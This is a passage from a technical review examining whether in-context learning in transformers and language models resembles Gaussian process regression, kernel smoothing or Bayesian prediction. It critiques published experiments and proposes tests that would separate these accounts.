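A larger benefit appeared when the inputs moved outside the training range. *Scalable Spatiotemporal Inference with Biased Scan Attention Transformer Neural Processes* (Jenson, Navott and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later model, BSA-TNP, which can leave positions out of the tokens, so position enters the network only through the kernel term. That term depends on distances, so shifting all the inputs by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, as in a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel. On two-dimensional functions, BSA-TNP had a log loss of −0.32 both on the training range and after a shift of 10 units, while the ordinary model's loss rose from −0.27 to about 20.

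The built-in kernel has to match the symmetry of the problem. For functions defined on a sphere, Jenson and colleagues found that rotating the inputs raised the loss of a kernel based on straight-line coordinate differences from −0.01 to 0.08. With a kernel based on distance along the surface, the loss stayed at −0.01.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) built KernelICL from TabICL, a transformer pretrained to classify table rows from labelled examples. They replaced TabICL's final neural network with kernel smoothing, so every prediction is a weighted average of the context labels. To make the similarity symmetric, they processed each context example a second time as if it were a query, so identical inputs get identical vectors.

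The table shows the average accuracy on 55 binary classification datasets.

| Final layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87% |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.79% |
| Neural network, with the same extra training | 82.91% |
| Original TabICL, single model | 83.05% |

Miftachov and colleagues found that the kernel layer barely reduced accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a Gaussian-kernel prediction typically spread its weight as widely as an even average over 29% of the examples, which is too many for a person to check. Using only the five nearest neighbours reduced accuracy to 81.28%.

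KernelICL's weights depend on the labels, because a transformer first combines the labels with the inputs to produce the vectors that the kernel compares. KernelICL is therefore not label-linear, even though its last step is a weighted average of labels. Correcting a mislabelled example with weight 0.1 would also change the other weights, so the prediction would not simply move by 0.1. The later workshop version, *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* (2026), makes the narrower claim of "prediction-layer inspectability", which fits the design better.

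### Similarity estimated from the labels

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes*, take the opposite approach and use the labels to decide which inputs are similar. In a periodic function, two distant inputs can have almost the same value if they lie a whole number of periods apart, but a network can recognise this only if it knows the period. For each frequency ω on a grid, the model measures how strongly the M context labels oscillate, after subtracting their mean $\bar y$:

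$$E(\omega)=\Big(\frac1M\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)\cos\omega x_i\Big)^2+\Big(\frac1M\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)\sin\omega x_i\Big)^2$$

A small network summarises the resulting spectrum as a few peaks. The model samples frequencies from these peaks and adds the corresponding sines and cosines of x to each token. On average, the dot product of these new features is a kernel with the estimated frequencies, so the model in effect sets the kernel for each context before computing attention.

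Chen and colleagues tested the model on functions drawn from Gaussian processes with randomly varying settings. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test labels, where higher is better.

| Functions | Ordinary transformer neural process | With frequencies estimated from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Matérn kernel | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Periodic kernel | −0.35 | 1.12 |

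We would expect this pattern if labels matter for similarity mainly when they reveal something important about the kernel. For the first two kernels, the labels reveal mostly a length scale, which the ordinary network already handled well. For the periodic kernel, they reveal which distant inputs should be treated as similar.

However, the ordinary network's attention could also use the labels, and it still failed on periodic functions, so access to the labels was not enough. Another model in the comparison, which works with differences between inputs and does not estimate frequencies, reached 0.20. Part of the improvement may come simply from having sine and cosine features. Testing a version with the same features but frequencies fixed in training would show how much of the gain depends on reading the period from the labels.

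## Do language models predict like Gaussian processes?

Most of the networks discussed so far trained only on regression problems drawn from a prior that the experimenter chose. Language models train on text, so nobody knows what prior over numerical functions they have, if any. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of a Gaussian process in the models' attention weights, their errors and the consistency of their predictions.

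### A theorem about long prompts

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that language models perform kernel smoothing on the examples in a prompt. They model text as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state produces each token and then changes at random. Each task has its own starting state. For an input x, let φ(x) be a list of numbers describing how the tokens of x change the probabilities of the hidden states, and let Σ be the covariance of φ over the training text. The proposed kernel and prediction are

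$$K(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x'),\qquad \hat p(x_*)=\frac{\sum_i K(x_*,x_i)\,e(y_i)}{\sum_i K(x_*,x_i)}$$

where e(y) is a vector with a 1 in the position of label y and zeros elsewhere.

The theorem compares this prediction with exact Bayesian inference on the same prompt. For n examples and a vocabulary of m tokens, with probability 1 − δ, the two differ in the probability of any label by at most about

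$$\eta^2\varepsilon_\theta+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}}$$

The first term grows with the mismatch between the task's inputs and the training text, and adding examples does not reduce it. The theorem also assumes that the separator between examples always marks the start of a new sequence. The tasks must also differ enough for the examples to identify the right one, even though a prompt made of unrelated examples is unlikely as ordinary text.

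The bound is weak at realistic prompt lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 95% confidence, its second term is 0.69 at 32 examples and falls to 0.1 only at about 1,500 examples.

A bigger problem is that the theorem's result is not specific to kernel smoothing. In the proof, the Bayesian prediction approaches the task's true label probabilities because the examples soon identify the task. The kernel prediction approaches the same probabilities, apart from the mismatch term. Any other method that finds the right answer with enough data would also agree with Bayesian inference in the limit.

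The kernel also differs from those in earlier sections because it can be negative. The proof drops the denominator, which leaves the average of $e(y_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x_*)$. This has the same form as Hsu and colleagues' construction, where the network does least squares on learned features using a covariance stored in its weights.

### Rebuilding answers from attention weights

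Han and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. They worked mainly with SST-2, a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each head, they took the strongest attention from the end of the prompt to any token of each example, and used these values to weight an average of the example labels. They took the label with the largest total as the reconstructed answer.

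The best head, in layer 17, reproduced the model's own answer 89.2% of the time and the correct answer 86.4% of the time. Several other heads in the middle layers also did well. This is striking for such a simple formula, but Han and colleagues chose the best of 448 heads, and random guessing between two labels would match about half the answers.

The reconstruction could also work without the head comparing reviews. Attention was concentrated on the label tokens, whose key vectors can encode the labels. By layer 17, the last token may already encode a guess that the new review is positive. A head that then attended to every "positive" label would give the same reconstructed answer, even though its weights came from the labels rather than from similarity between inputs. Computing attention weights from the inputs alone would rule this out, but GPT-J is not restricted in this way. Han and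 colleagues did find that attention in these heads correlated with how similar the model's continuations of two texts are when it sees each text alone, but they describe the correlation as not high.

Results on the other tasks were weaker, and some conflict. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best head's reconstruction reportedly matched the model's answer 62.8% of the time. But the same method was reportedly correct on 97.4% of MNLI questions, while the model was correct on 38.3%. With those accuracies, the two can agree on at most 40.9% of the questions, so the figures cannot all describe the same head and questions.

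### Qwen-3 on functions from known Gaussian processes

A more direct test gives a language model numerical examples and compares its errors with those of a Gaussian process. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They used functions from Gaussian processes with either a Gaussian kernel, which gives very smooth functions, or a Matérn kernel with smoothness ½, which gives jagged ones. The length scale was 1 or 8, and inputs ranged from 0 to 29. For each kernel and number of input dimensions, they drew 200 functions and showed the model 0 to 49 examples as text, followed by a new input.

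They plotted the mean absolute error against the number of examples, with the error of Gaussian process regression on the same data as a lower reference and the expected error of copying the nearest example's label as an upper one. Qwen-3's error was well below the upper reference and generally approached that of the Gaussian process as examples accumulated. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

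A model can beat the nearest-neighbour reference without using the inputs at all. The functions and the noise each had a variance of 0.001. The researchers scored predictions against noisy labels, so even someone who knew the function exactly would have a mean absolute error of 0.025. Always answering zero gives 0.036. Copying the nearest label adds that label's noise, so the error is also 0.036 if an example lies exactly at the query, and larger otherwise. Part of the early fall in error may simply be the model learning from the first few examples that the labels are small.

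The model families still differ in this comparison. Among the Llama models, only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, sometimes beat the nearest-neighbour reference, so the smaller ones did worse than always predicting zero. The Mistral models performed very poorly, while Google's Gemma models did better than Llama.

### Beating the lower bound

For functions with a short length scale, Qwen-3's error fell below the supposed lower bound after a few examples. If the reference is the correct posterior, no method can beat that bound on average, because the posterior's predictive distribution is normal, so its mean is also its median, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Either the difference was due to chance or the reference was not the correct posterior.

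Akata and colleagues do not state whether they fixed the reference's settings or fitted them to the examples. In a separate analysis, they used Gaussian processes with a variance of 1, which is 1,000 times the variance of the functions. A reference with that setting would treat nearly all the noise in the labels as part of the function. We can see the effect in the earlier example with context inputs at 0 and 1, a query at 2 and a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1:

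| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with the correct variance, 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Always zero | 0.036 |
| Gaussian process with variance 1 | 0.039 |

A language model that always answered near zero would beat the misspecified process here. Fitting the variance and length scale to a few noisy labels could cause similar errors. Both problems would be worst with short length scales and few examples, which is where Qwen-3 beat the reference. A poor reference is therefore a better explanation for the result than a language model that outperforms Gaussian process prediction.

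### Which kernel fits the predictions best

Akata and colleagues also asked which Gaussian process best describes the models' predictions. They conditioned processes with different kernels on the same examples and calculated the log-likelihood of the language model's prediction under each. For one-dimensional functions, the predictions were most likely under the Matérn kernel, which produces jagged functions, and least likely under the Gaussian kernel, whichever kernel had generated the functions. They concluded that the models are biased toward rough functions.

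They also identify a serious problem with this method. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between the examples, so its predictive distribution is broader and penalises misses less. For example, an answer that misses the mean by 0.1 has a log density of 0.88 under a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, but −2.97 if the standard deviation is 0.03. When Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that had a Gaussian kernel, its predictions were also much more likely under the Matérn kernel. The method would therefore find a preference for rough functions even in a predictor that assumed smooth ones.

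Breadth alone cannot explain the result. If the predicting and scoring processes had the same settings, every prediction would equal the scoring mean, where a narrow distribution has a higher density than a broad one. The two processes probably had different settings, so the test compared variances and length scales as well as kernels.

Their correction adds an extra variance τ² to every predictive distribution, with one value fitted across all the kernels. This reduces the advantage of broad distributions. After the correction, smoother kernels fitted the answers better for some functions, but a preference for short length scales remained within the Gaussian kernel. The claim that language models are biased toward rough functions therefore comes mostly from the uncorrected method.

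The absolute fit was also poor. For the 14-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, the average log-likelihood under the Gaussian kernel with length scale 8 was −3,500, equivalent to a root-mean-square miss of about 84 predictive standard deviations. Even for the best Gaussian kernel, with length scale 1, the miss was about 9 standard deviations. A few very bad answers could dominate these averages. Still, ranking the kernels does not show that any of them describes the model well.

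In three and four dimensions, the ranking reversed and the Gaussian kernel was the most likely. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards smoother functions in higher dimensions, but there seems to be a simpler explanation. In four dimensions, the average log-likelihood per prediction was about −0.88 for the Matérn kernel and −0.75 for the Gaussian kernel. These values were almost the same for both model sizes and both types of function. For comparison, a normal distribution with variance 1 has a log density of −0.92 at its centre. With so few examples in so large a space, the Gaussian processes used for scoring had barely moved from their priors, and the labels were tiny compared with the assumed variance. Any answer near zero would have scored higher under the Gaussian kernel because its distribution was slightly narrower.

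### What fine-tuning changed

Akata and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 on smooth one-dimensional functions with length scale 8, adjusting only small matrices added to each layer. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the correct number. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had the model produce several answers and rewarded those with smaller errors. Both methods lowered the error on new functions towards the Gaussian process reference.

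The table gives the average log-likelihood of the answers under the Gaussian kernel with length scale 8, after 2,000 training steps.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion parameters, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion parameters, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion parameters, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

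GRPO raised the likelihood in every row. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it on rough functions, which Akata and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model memorised the training data. They conclude that both methods can bias a model towards the training functions.

The evidence for a shift in inductive bias is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. On smooth functions, the smaller model's likelihood rose at all five length scales tested, and length scale 1 still fitted best after training on length scale 8. Fewer large errors alone would produce the same pattern. A model that had learned a bias toward smooth functions should also follow the smooth process more closely on rough functions, but supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect.

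### Order and the martingale property

Some properties of Gaussian process prediction hold for every kernel, so we can test them without knowing a language model's prior. One is that the prediction doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Reordering them rearranges the rows and columns of K and the entries of y in the same way, so the prediction $k(x_*,X)(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$ stays the same.

Two features of language models can make the order of examples matter. Positional encodings mark each token's position in the sequence. A causal mask lets information pass only forward, so moving an example changes which other examples can influence it. The mask can reveal position even without an encoding. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports that removing positional encodings from the sequential part of its model did not change performance on Gaussian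 process functions, and cites earlier findings that causal transformers can infer position. An ordinary causal transformer did substantially worse on these functions than the paper's model, which processes the context as an unordered set.

Bayesian prediction makes a stronger demand than ignoring the order of the observed examples. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same values has the same probability. By a theorem of de Finetti, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if nature first drew a hidden parameter θ and then drew each value independently given θ. After observing $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the distribution of a later value is

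$$p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})=\int p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid z_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

The right-hand side does not contain k, so the prediction is the same for the next value and for one a hundred steps later. We can also calculate the prediction two steps ahead by averaging over the possible next values. Setting the two equal gives

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=\sum_{z'}p(Z_{n+1}=z'\mid z_{1:n})\;p(Z_{n+2}=z\mid z_{1:n},\,Z_{n+1}=z')$$

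Under the martingale property, a model's prediction may change when it generates its own next observation and adds it to the context, but the average change must be zero because the generated observation adds no information about the world.

If a coin's chance of heads is initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the Bayesian probability of heads after three heads in four flips is 4/6, or 2/3. An invented head, which has probability 2/3, would raise it to 5/7, and an invented tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before the invented flip.

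A Gaussian process has the same property. Adding a label y′ at a new input x′ moves the mean at the query by a fixed multiple of y′ − m(x′), and this difference averages zero if y′ is drawn from the process's own predictive distribution. Kernel smoothing violates the property even though it ignores the order of the examples. In the running example, with label 1 at input 0 and label 0 at input 1, kernel smoothing predicts 0.18 at input 2 and 0.08 at input 3. Adding its own prediction at input 3 to the context lowers its prediction at input 2 to 0.13. If language models perform kernel smoothing, as Han and colleagues propose, they should generally fail the martingale test.

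A predictor can pass the test without being Bayesian for exchangeable data. Suppose a predictor of coin flips starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the flips follow its own forecasts, its prediction stays the same on average, so it passes the test. But it predicts 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head, so its predictions depend on the order of the results.

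### Violations in language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses statistical tests to check whether predictions from Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfy the martingale property. Its three experiments use synthetic data from known processes, including coin flips and normally distributed numbers. In each experiment, a model received some observations and then generated more, each conditioned on everything before it.

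Over short generated sequences, the models' predictions could satisfy the property. Over longer ones, a model's own output systematically shifted its predictions. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way it would in Bayesian inference. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

They give a clinical trial as an example of why this matters. Suppose a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. The order in which the model generates the missing patients should not affect the forecast, because patient order carries no information, but it can if the model violates exchangeability.

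The experiments are good evidence against Bayesian prediction under an exchangeable model, and so against Gaussian process prediction with any kernel. They don't rule out every Bayesian account. A language model defines a joint distribution over whole sequences and generates each token by conditioning on the earlier ones. Its implicit prior may be one in which order matters. Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the argument for order invariance fails if the distribution drifts within a prompt, as it constantly does in ordinary text. On this reading, the model treats a list of coin flips a little like text, an assumption that is coherent but fits coin flips poorly.

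### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but argue that this is the wrong standard. They propose to measure how much log loss the violations cost. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and $\bar q$ the average of these predictions over orderings. Then

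$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

The term J is the extra loss from using one arbitrary ordering instead of the average over orderings. For example, if the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6 and two orderings give 0.5 and 0.7, their average is also 0.6, so the entire loss of 0.03 bits comes from order.

Qwen2.5 models came close to Bayesian prediction on coin flips. After 256 flips, the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.020 bits from the exact Bayesian answer, and those of the 14-billion-parameter model were 0.011 bits from it. Chlon and colleagues measured these distances after mixing in a 1% uniform distribution to prevent extreme probabilities.

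Their regression results are more relevant to the Gaussian process analogy, because Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. In this task, the 7-billion-parameter model had to predict a digit from 0 to 9, given a list of input and label pairs.

| Examples | Distance from Bayesian prediction (bits) | Distance from least squares with fixed noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.774 | 1.427 |
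| 8 | 0.591 | 0.885 |
| 16 | 0.473 | 0.625 |

The model was closer to the Bayesian distribution, which widens where the examples provide little information, than to least squares, which has the same uncertainty everywhere. This is some of the best evidence that a language model adjusts its uncertainty roughly as a Gaussian process would. But half a bit per digit is a large error. The error was still 0.131 bits with 100 examples, and it was 0.318 bits with two input variables.

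The difference between the two distances shrank from 0.65 bits at 4 examples to 0.15 bits at 16. This is expected because the Bayesian and least-squares predictions converge as examples accumulate. Short contexts are therefore the better test.

Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order effect to positional encodings. In Qwen2.5, they restarted the position count at the beginning of every example, leaving the tokens and weights unchanged. The variance across orderings fell about 21-fold, though the loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. They also trained small transformers from scratch, and the effect disappeared without positional encodings. They conclude that the encoding causes the violations, not the architecture. However, they designed these small networks so that order could not matter without the encoding. Language models also have causal masks, which may explain the variance that remained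 in Qwen2.5.

The reply weakens the claim that language models are Bayesian more than it rescues it. It replaces a claim about what a model computes from a prompt with one about an average over many prompts, which the model never computes in a single forward pass. Averaging over all orderings makes any predictor independent of order, and the inequality J ≥ 0 holds for any predictor because the logarithm is concave, so neither result is evidence of Bayesian prediction. The remaining evidence is the small distance between $\bar q$ and the exact answer, which is convincing for coin flips and much less so for regression.

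The practical part of the argument is sound, since some violations increase the loss only slightly. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orderings reduced the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats. The effect can be larger when a model answers questions from retrieved passages, where averaging over orderings reduced the loss by about 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5 and about 0.01 for Llama 3.1.

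### Drift that settles

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to answer the same question many times in one sequence, so each answer could influence the next. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

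With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. This differs from the earlier finding that drift appeared in longer sequences, though the tasks were also very different. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also removed most of it.

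The probabilities did not settle on better answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers used its long sequence of answers. Starting with five independent answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%, but the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues stress that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, which is itself necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

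Two simple behaviours would also pass this test. A model that ignored its previous answers would have constant probabilities, and one that repeated each earlier answer in proportion to its frequency would have constant probabilities on average. Neither model has to infer anything about the question from its own answers, so low drift after fine-tuning is weak evidence of Bayesian inference and almost no evidence about kernels.

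## How to design a test that separates the views

A close match on ordinary test data is weak evidence for any one algorithm. In a revised version of their paper, Yan and colleagues compare the trained networks with five solvers instead of four, adding Richardson iteration without the preconditioner, and they compare kernel coefficients instead of errors. The late layers match all five solvers about equally well, as expected of methods that converge to the same answer. Yan and colleagues now conclude that such similarity does not by itself identify the algorithm. A better test uses problems on which the candidate algorithms produce different results.

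### Problems on which algorithms disagree

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) provide the best template for such a test. They trained transformers on linear functions of eight-dimensional inputs and looked especially at contexts with fewer than eight examples, where infinitely many linear functions fit the data exactly.

A smaller case shows why this helps. Suppose a linear function of two inputs has the value 2 at (2, 1), without noise, and the query is (0, 1). Least squares with the shortest coefficient vector that fits, (0.8, 0.4), predicts 0.4. Ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 0.33. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, (1, 0), predicts 0, and copying the nearest label gives 2. After a second noiseless example in another direction, only one linear function fits, so least squares and the fit with the smallest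 absolute sum give the same prediction for every query.

Akyürek and colleagues compared predictors by averaging the squared difference between their predictions on the same contexts and queries. They also fitted a linear function to each predictor's outputs and compared the coefficients. By both measures, a 16-layer transformer trained on noiseless labels was much closer to least squares than to nearest neighbours or a single gradient step.

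With noisy labels, the correct predictor is ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues tried five values of this ratio, and the correct λ matched the transformer's predictions best every time. When the ratio was 1/4, the average squared difference was 0.00003 for λ = 1/4, against 0.00045 for λ = 1/9 and 0.00075 for λ = 4/9. The match is convincing because values of λ on both sides of the correct one fit more than ten times worse.

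The best match also depended on the network's depth. On noiseless eight-dimensional problems, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. A result at one depth may therefore not hold at another.

We can separate kernel solvers in the same way, by designing contexts on which they need different numbers of steps. In the revised experiments, plain and preconditioned Richardson iteration needed about the same number on all three input distributions. An uneven context would separate them. Suppose nine of ten noiseless examples share one input and the tenth is far away, so that K has two nonzero eigenvalues, 9 and 1. With the best fixed step size, plain Richardson iteration removes 20% of the remaining error per step, so about a third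 is left after five steps. Dividing by the row sums makes both eigenvalues 1, so the preconditioned version finishes in one step, while conjugate gradient takes two. The network's training data would have to include uneven contexts, since otherwise a failure could be due to unfamiliar inputs.

### Measuring the distance from the exact answer

Most studies report test error, which is a weak measure of agreement. Wakayama and Suzuki's identity splits the error into the posterior variance and the Bayes gap, which is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the exact posterior mean. Only the gap depends on the network, and it can be a small part of the total.

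Suppose the gap is 1% of the posterior variance and the test set has 256 contexts. If the errors are roughly normal, the average test error has a standard error of about 9% of the posterior variance, which is nine times the gap. We can instead average the squared distance between the network's prediction and the exact mean over the same 256 contexts, which measures the gap to within about 9% of its value.

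The experimenter should also measure how far apart the candidates are. If two candidates differ by a root-mean-square distance D, a network less than D/2 from one is closer to it than to the other. If the network is much farther from both candidates than they are from each other, the comparison is unlikely to show that the network implements either.

### What each view predicts

The table lists nine tests. The functions come from a Gaussian process with one kernel and one noise level, except where a row changes the training data. The averaging column is for a single softmax average whose weights depend only on the inputs, and the solver column is for a solver with fixed step sizes.

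| Test | Similarity averaging | Kernel solver | Bayesian prediction | Local match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and add labels | Predictions scale and add | Predictions scale and add | Predictions scale and add | Holds only for labels of familiar size |
| Differentiate the prediction by each label | Weights are never negative and sum to one | k(x\*, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹, with negative weights | Same as the solver | Same as the solver only on familiar inputs |
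| Mix kernels in training | Weights ignore the labels | Weights ignore the labels, unless each kernel has its own solver | Weights change with the labels | Correct only for kernels like those in the mixture |
| Change the noise at test time | Weights stay the same | Weights stay the same | Weights adapt only if the noise varied in training | Errors grow at unfamiliar noise levels |
| Lengthen the context | Error falls slowly | Network falls gradually behind the exact answer | Network stays at the exact answer | Network fails beyond its training lengths |
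| Permute the examples | No change | No change | No change | No change on familiar contexts |
| Remove label access from attention | No loss | No loss | Loss only with mixed kernels | No clear prediction |
| Change the layer state said to hold the solver's iterate | No such state exists | Prediction moves by a known amount | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Train on two-valued functions with a Gaussian process's covariance, and observe y at the query | y | 0.667y | tanh(2y) | tanh(2y) for familiar labels |

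### Tests that change the labels

Scaling the labels is the cheapest test, but after an increase as large as Liu and colleagues' tenfold one, a failure may only mean that the labels were outside the training range. A gentler version avoids this ambiguity. Draw two label vectors u and v independently from the training process, at the same inputs. For a zero-mean Gaussian process, (u + v)/√2 has the same distribution as u, so the combined labels are no more unusual than ordinary training data. A label-linear network must satisfy

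$$\hat y\Big(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}\Big)=\frac{\hat y(u)+\hat y(v)}{\sqrt2}$$

The experimenter can then multiply the labels by 2, 4 and 8 to find where linearity breaks down.

The derivative of the prediction with respect to each label gives more detail. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, these derivatives are the weights on the labels, which don't depend on the label values. In the noiseless two-point example, they are −0.37 and 0.83. Garg and colleagues instead differentiated with respect to the query, which shows how the prediction changes with the query but not how it depends on the labels.

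In the revised version of their paper, Yan and colleagues come closer to a test that separates the views. For each context, they collect a layer's predictions at 200 new queries and solve for the coefficients c that best reproduce them as a weighted sum of kernels. The cosine similarity between these coefficients and the exact ones rose steadily with depth. However, cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the coefficients, and the method cannot test whether predictions are linear in the labels because it keeps the labels fixed.

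Negative weights alone are weak evidence of a kernel solver. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* shows that a single layer with positive and negative heads can be a sum of two kernel smoothers, one applied to the context and the other to a copy with the signs of all inputs and labels reversed. With context inputs at 0 and 1, a query at 2 and the product of the inputs as the attention score, this sum gives weights of −0.76 and 0.76. These have the same signs as the Gaussian process weights, but they sum to zero, while the Gaussian process weights sum to 0.46.

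Uncertainty about the kernel can also produce negative derivatives. In the earlier example, the three points have pairwise correlations of either 0.9 or 0, and the first label's weight is 0.474 under the first kernel and 0 under the second. The derivative of the Bayesian mean with respect to that label is 0.33 when the labels are (0, 0), 0.45 when they are (1, 1), and −0.24 when they are (1, 0). In the last case, raising the first label makes it less likely that the points are correlated. The experimenter therefore has to compare the whole row of weights with the exact values at several label vectors.

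### Tests that change the kernel, noise or context

The mixed-kernel test needs only two kernels, but a network could pass it by running a solver for each. Kang and colleagues suggest that their construction could handle a finite mixture if each kernel had its own attention head and another module supplied the mixture weights. Anyone testing the solver view should therefore decide beforehand whether that view includes networks that combine several solvers.

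Yan and colleagues' noise test could not separate the solver view from the Bayesian view because each network was trained at a single noise level. Training one network at many noise levels would separate them, since a Bayesian predictor can estimate the noise from the scatter of the labels and a fixed solver cannot.

Position encodings can interfere with tests on longer contexts. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on up to 40 examples of linear functions and found that removing the encodings greatly improved predictions beyond 40 examples but barely changed them on shorter contexts. If a network without encodings still fails on long contexts, the way it fails can help separate the views. At a fixed noise variance, the solver needs more steps on longer contexts, and in Yan and colleagues' trained networks, longer contexts generally needed more layers to reach a given similarity. A solver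 with too few layers should therefore fall behind gradually as the context grows, whereas a sudden failure just past the training length would favour the local-match view.

For the permutation test, the variance of the prediction across orders of the examples is a better measure than the error, which Panwar and colleagues used, because the variance is part of the Bayes gap. The gap averaged over orders equals the gap of the averaged prediction plus this variance.

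The martingale test is stricter, but it requires a network that outputs a distribution and, for regression, future inputs. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that these networks do not model future inputs. In a synthetic experiment, the researcher can simply draw these inputs from the known input distribution.

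Testing the effect of removing labels from the attention weights requires four networks. Two use the labels to compute attention weights and two do not, and in each pair one network is trained on a single kernel and the other on a mixture of kernels. All four need the same size, amount of data and tuning effort. The restricted networks must also process the labels linearly, or their feed-forward layers could supply the missing nonlinearity. By the label-linearity proof, the restriction should then reduce the best achievable accuracy only on the mixture.

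### The same covariance with different functions

The clearest test draws functions from a non-Gaussian prior that has the same covariance as a Gaussian process. Kernel ridge regression depends only on the covariance and the noise variance, while Bayesian prediction depends on the whole prior.

Suppose a function's value at the query is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and we observe it once, at the query itself, with noise variance 0.5. The prior variance is 1, so kernel ridge regression predicts y/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667y. Bayes' rule instead weights the two possible values by how well they explain the label:

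$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid y]=\frac{e^{-(y-1)^2}-e^{-(y+1)^2}}{e^{-(y-1)^2}+e^{-(y+1)^2}}=\tanh(2y)$$

| Observed label | Kernel smoothing | Kernel ridge regression | Bayesian mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.999 |

At y = 2, the ridge prediction is outside the range of the function. The average squared error against the noiseless function is 0.333 for kernel ridge regression and 0.231 for the Bayesian mean. Kernel ridge regression is the best predictor that is linear in the labels for any zero-mean prior with this covariance, so a network with an expected error below 0.333 must use the labels nonlinearly.

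One example is not quite enough, because a network could compute the ridge prediction m and then use a feed-forward layer to turn it into tanh(3m), which is the Bayesian answer. Examples at different inputs rule this out. A random telegraph signal is a function that jumps between +1 and −1 at random times. If the jumps occur at a constant rate r, its covariance is

$$k(x,x')=e^{-2r|x-x'|}$$

This is also the covariance of a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel of smoothness ½. Suppose there is one example on each side of the query, at distances where the function's value has a correlation of 0.6 with its value at the query. Kernel ridge regression gives the two labels equal weight, so it predicts 0.48 for both the label pair (1.5, 0) and the pair (0.75, 0.75). The Bayesian mean is 0.60 for the first pair and 0.84 for the second, because a single large label can at most establish the function's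 sign at one input, while two moderate labels provide evidence from both sides. No function of the ridge prediction alone can produce both means. For longer contexts, the exact Bayesian mean is still easy to compute with the standard recursion for hidden Markov models.

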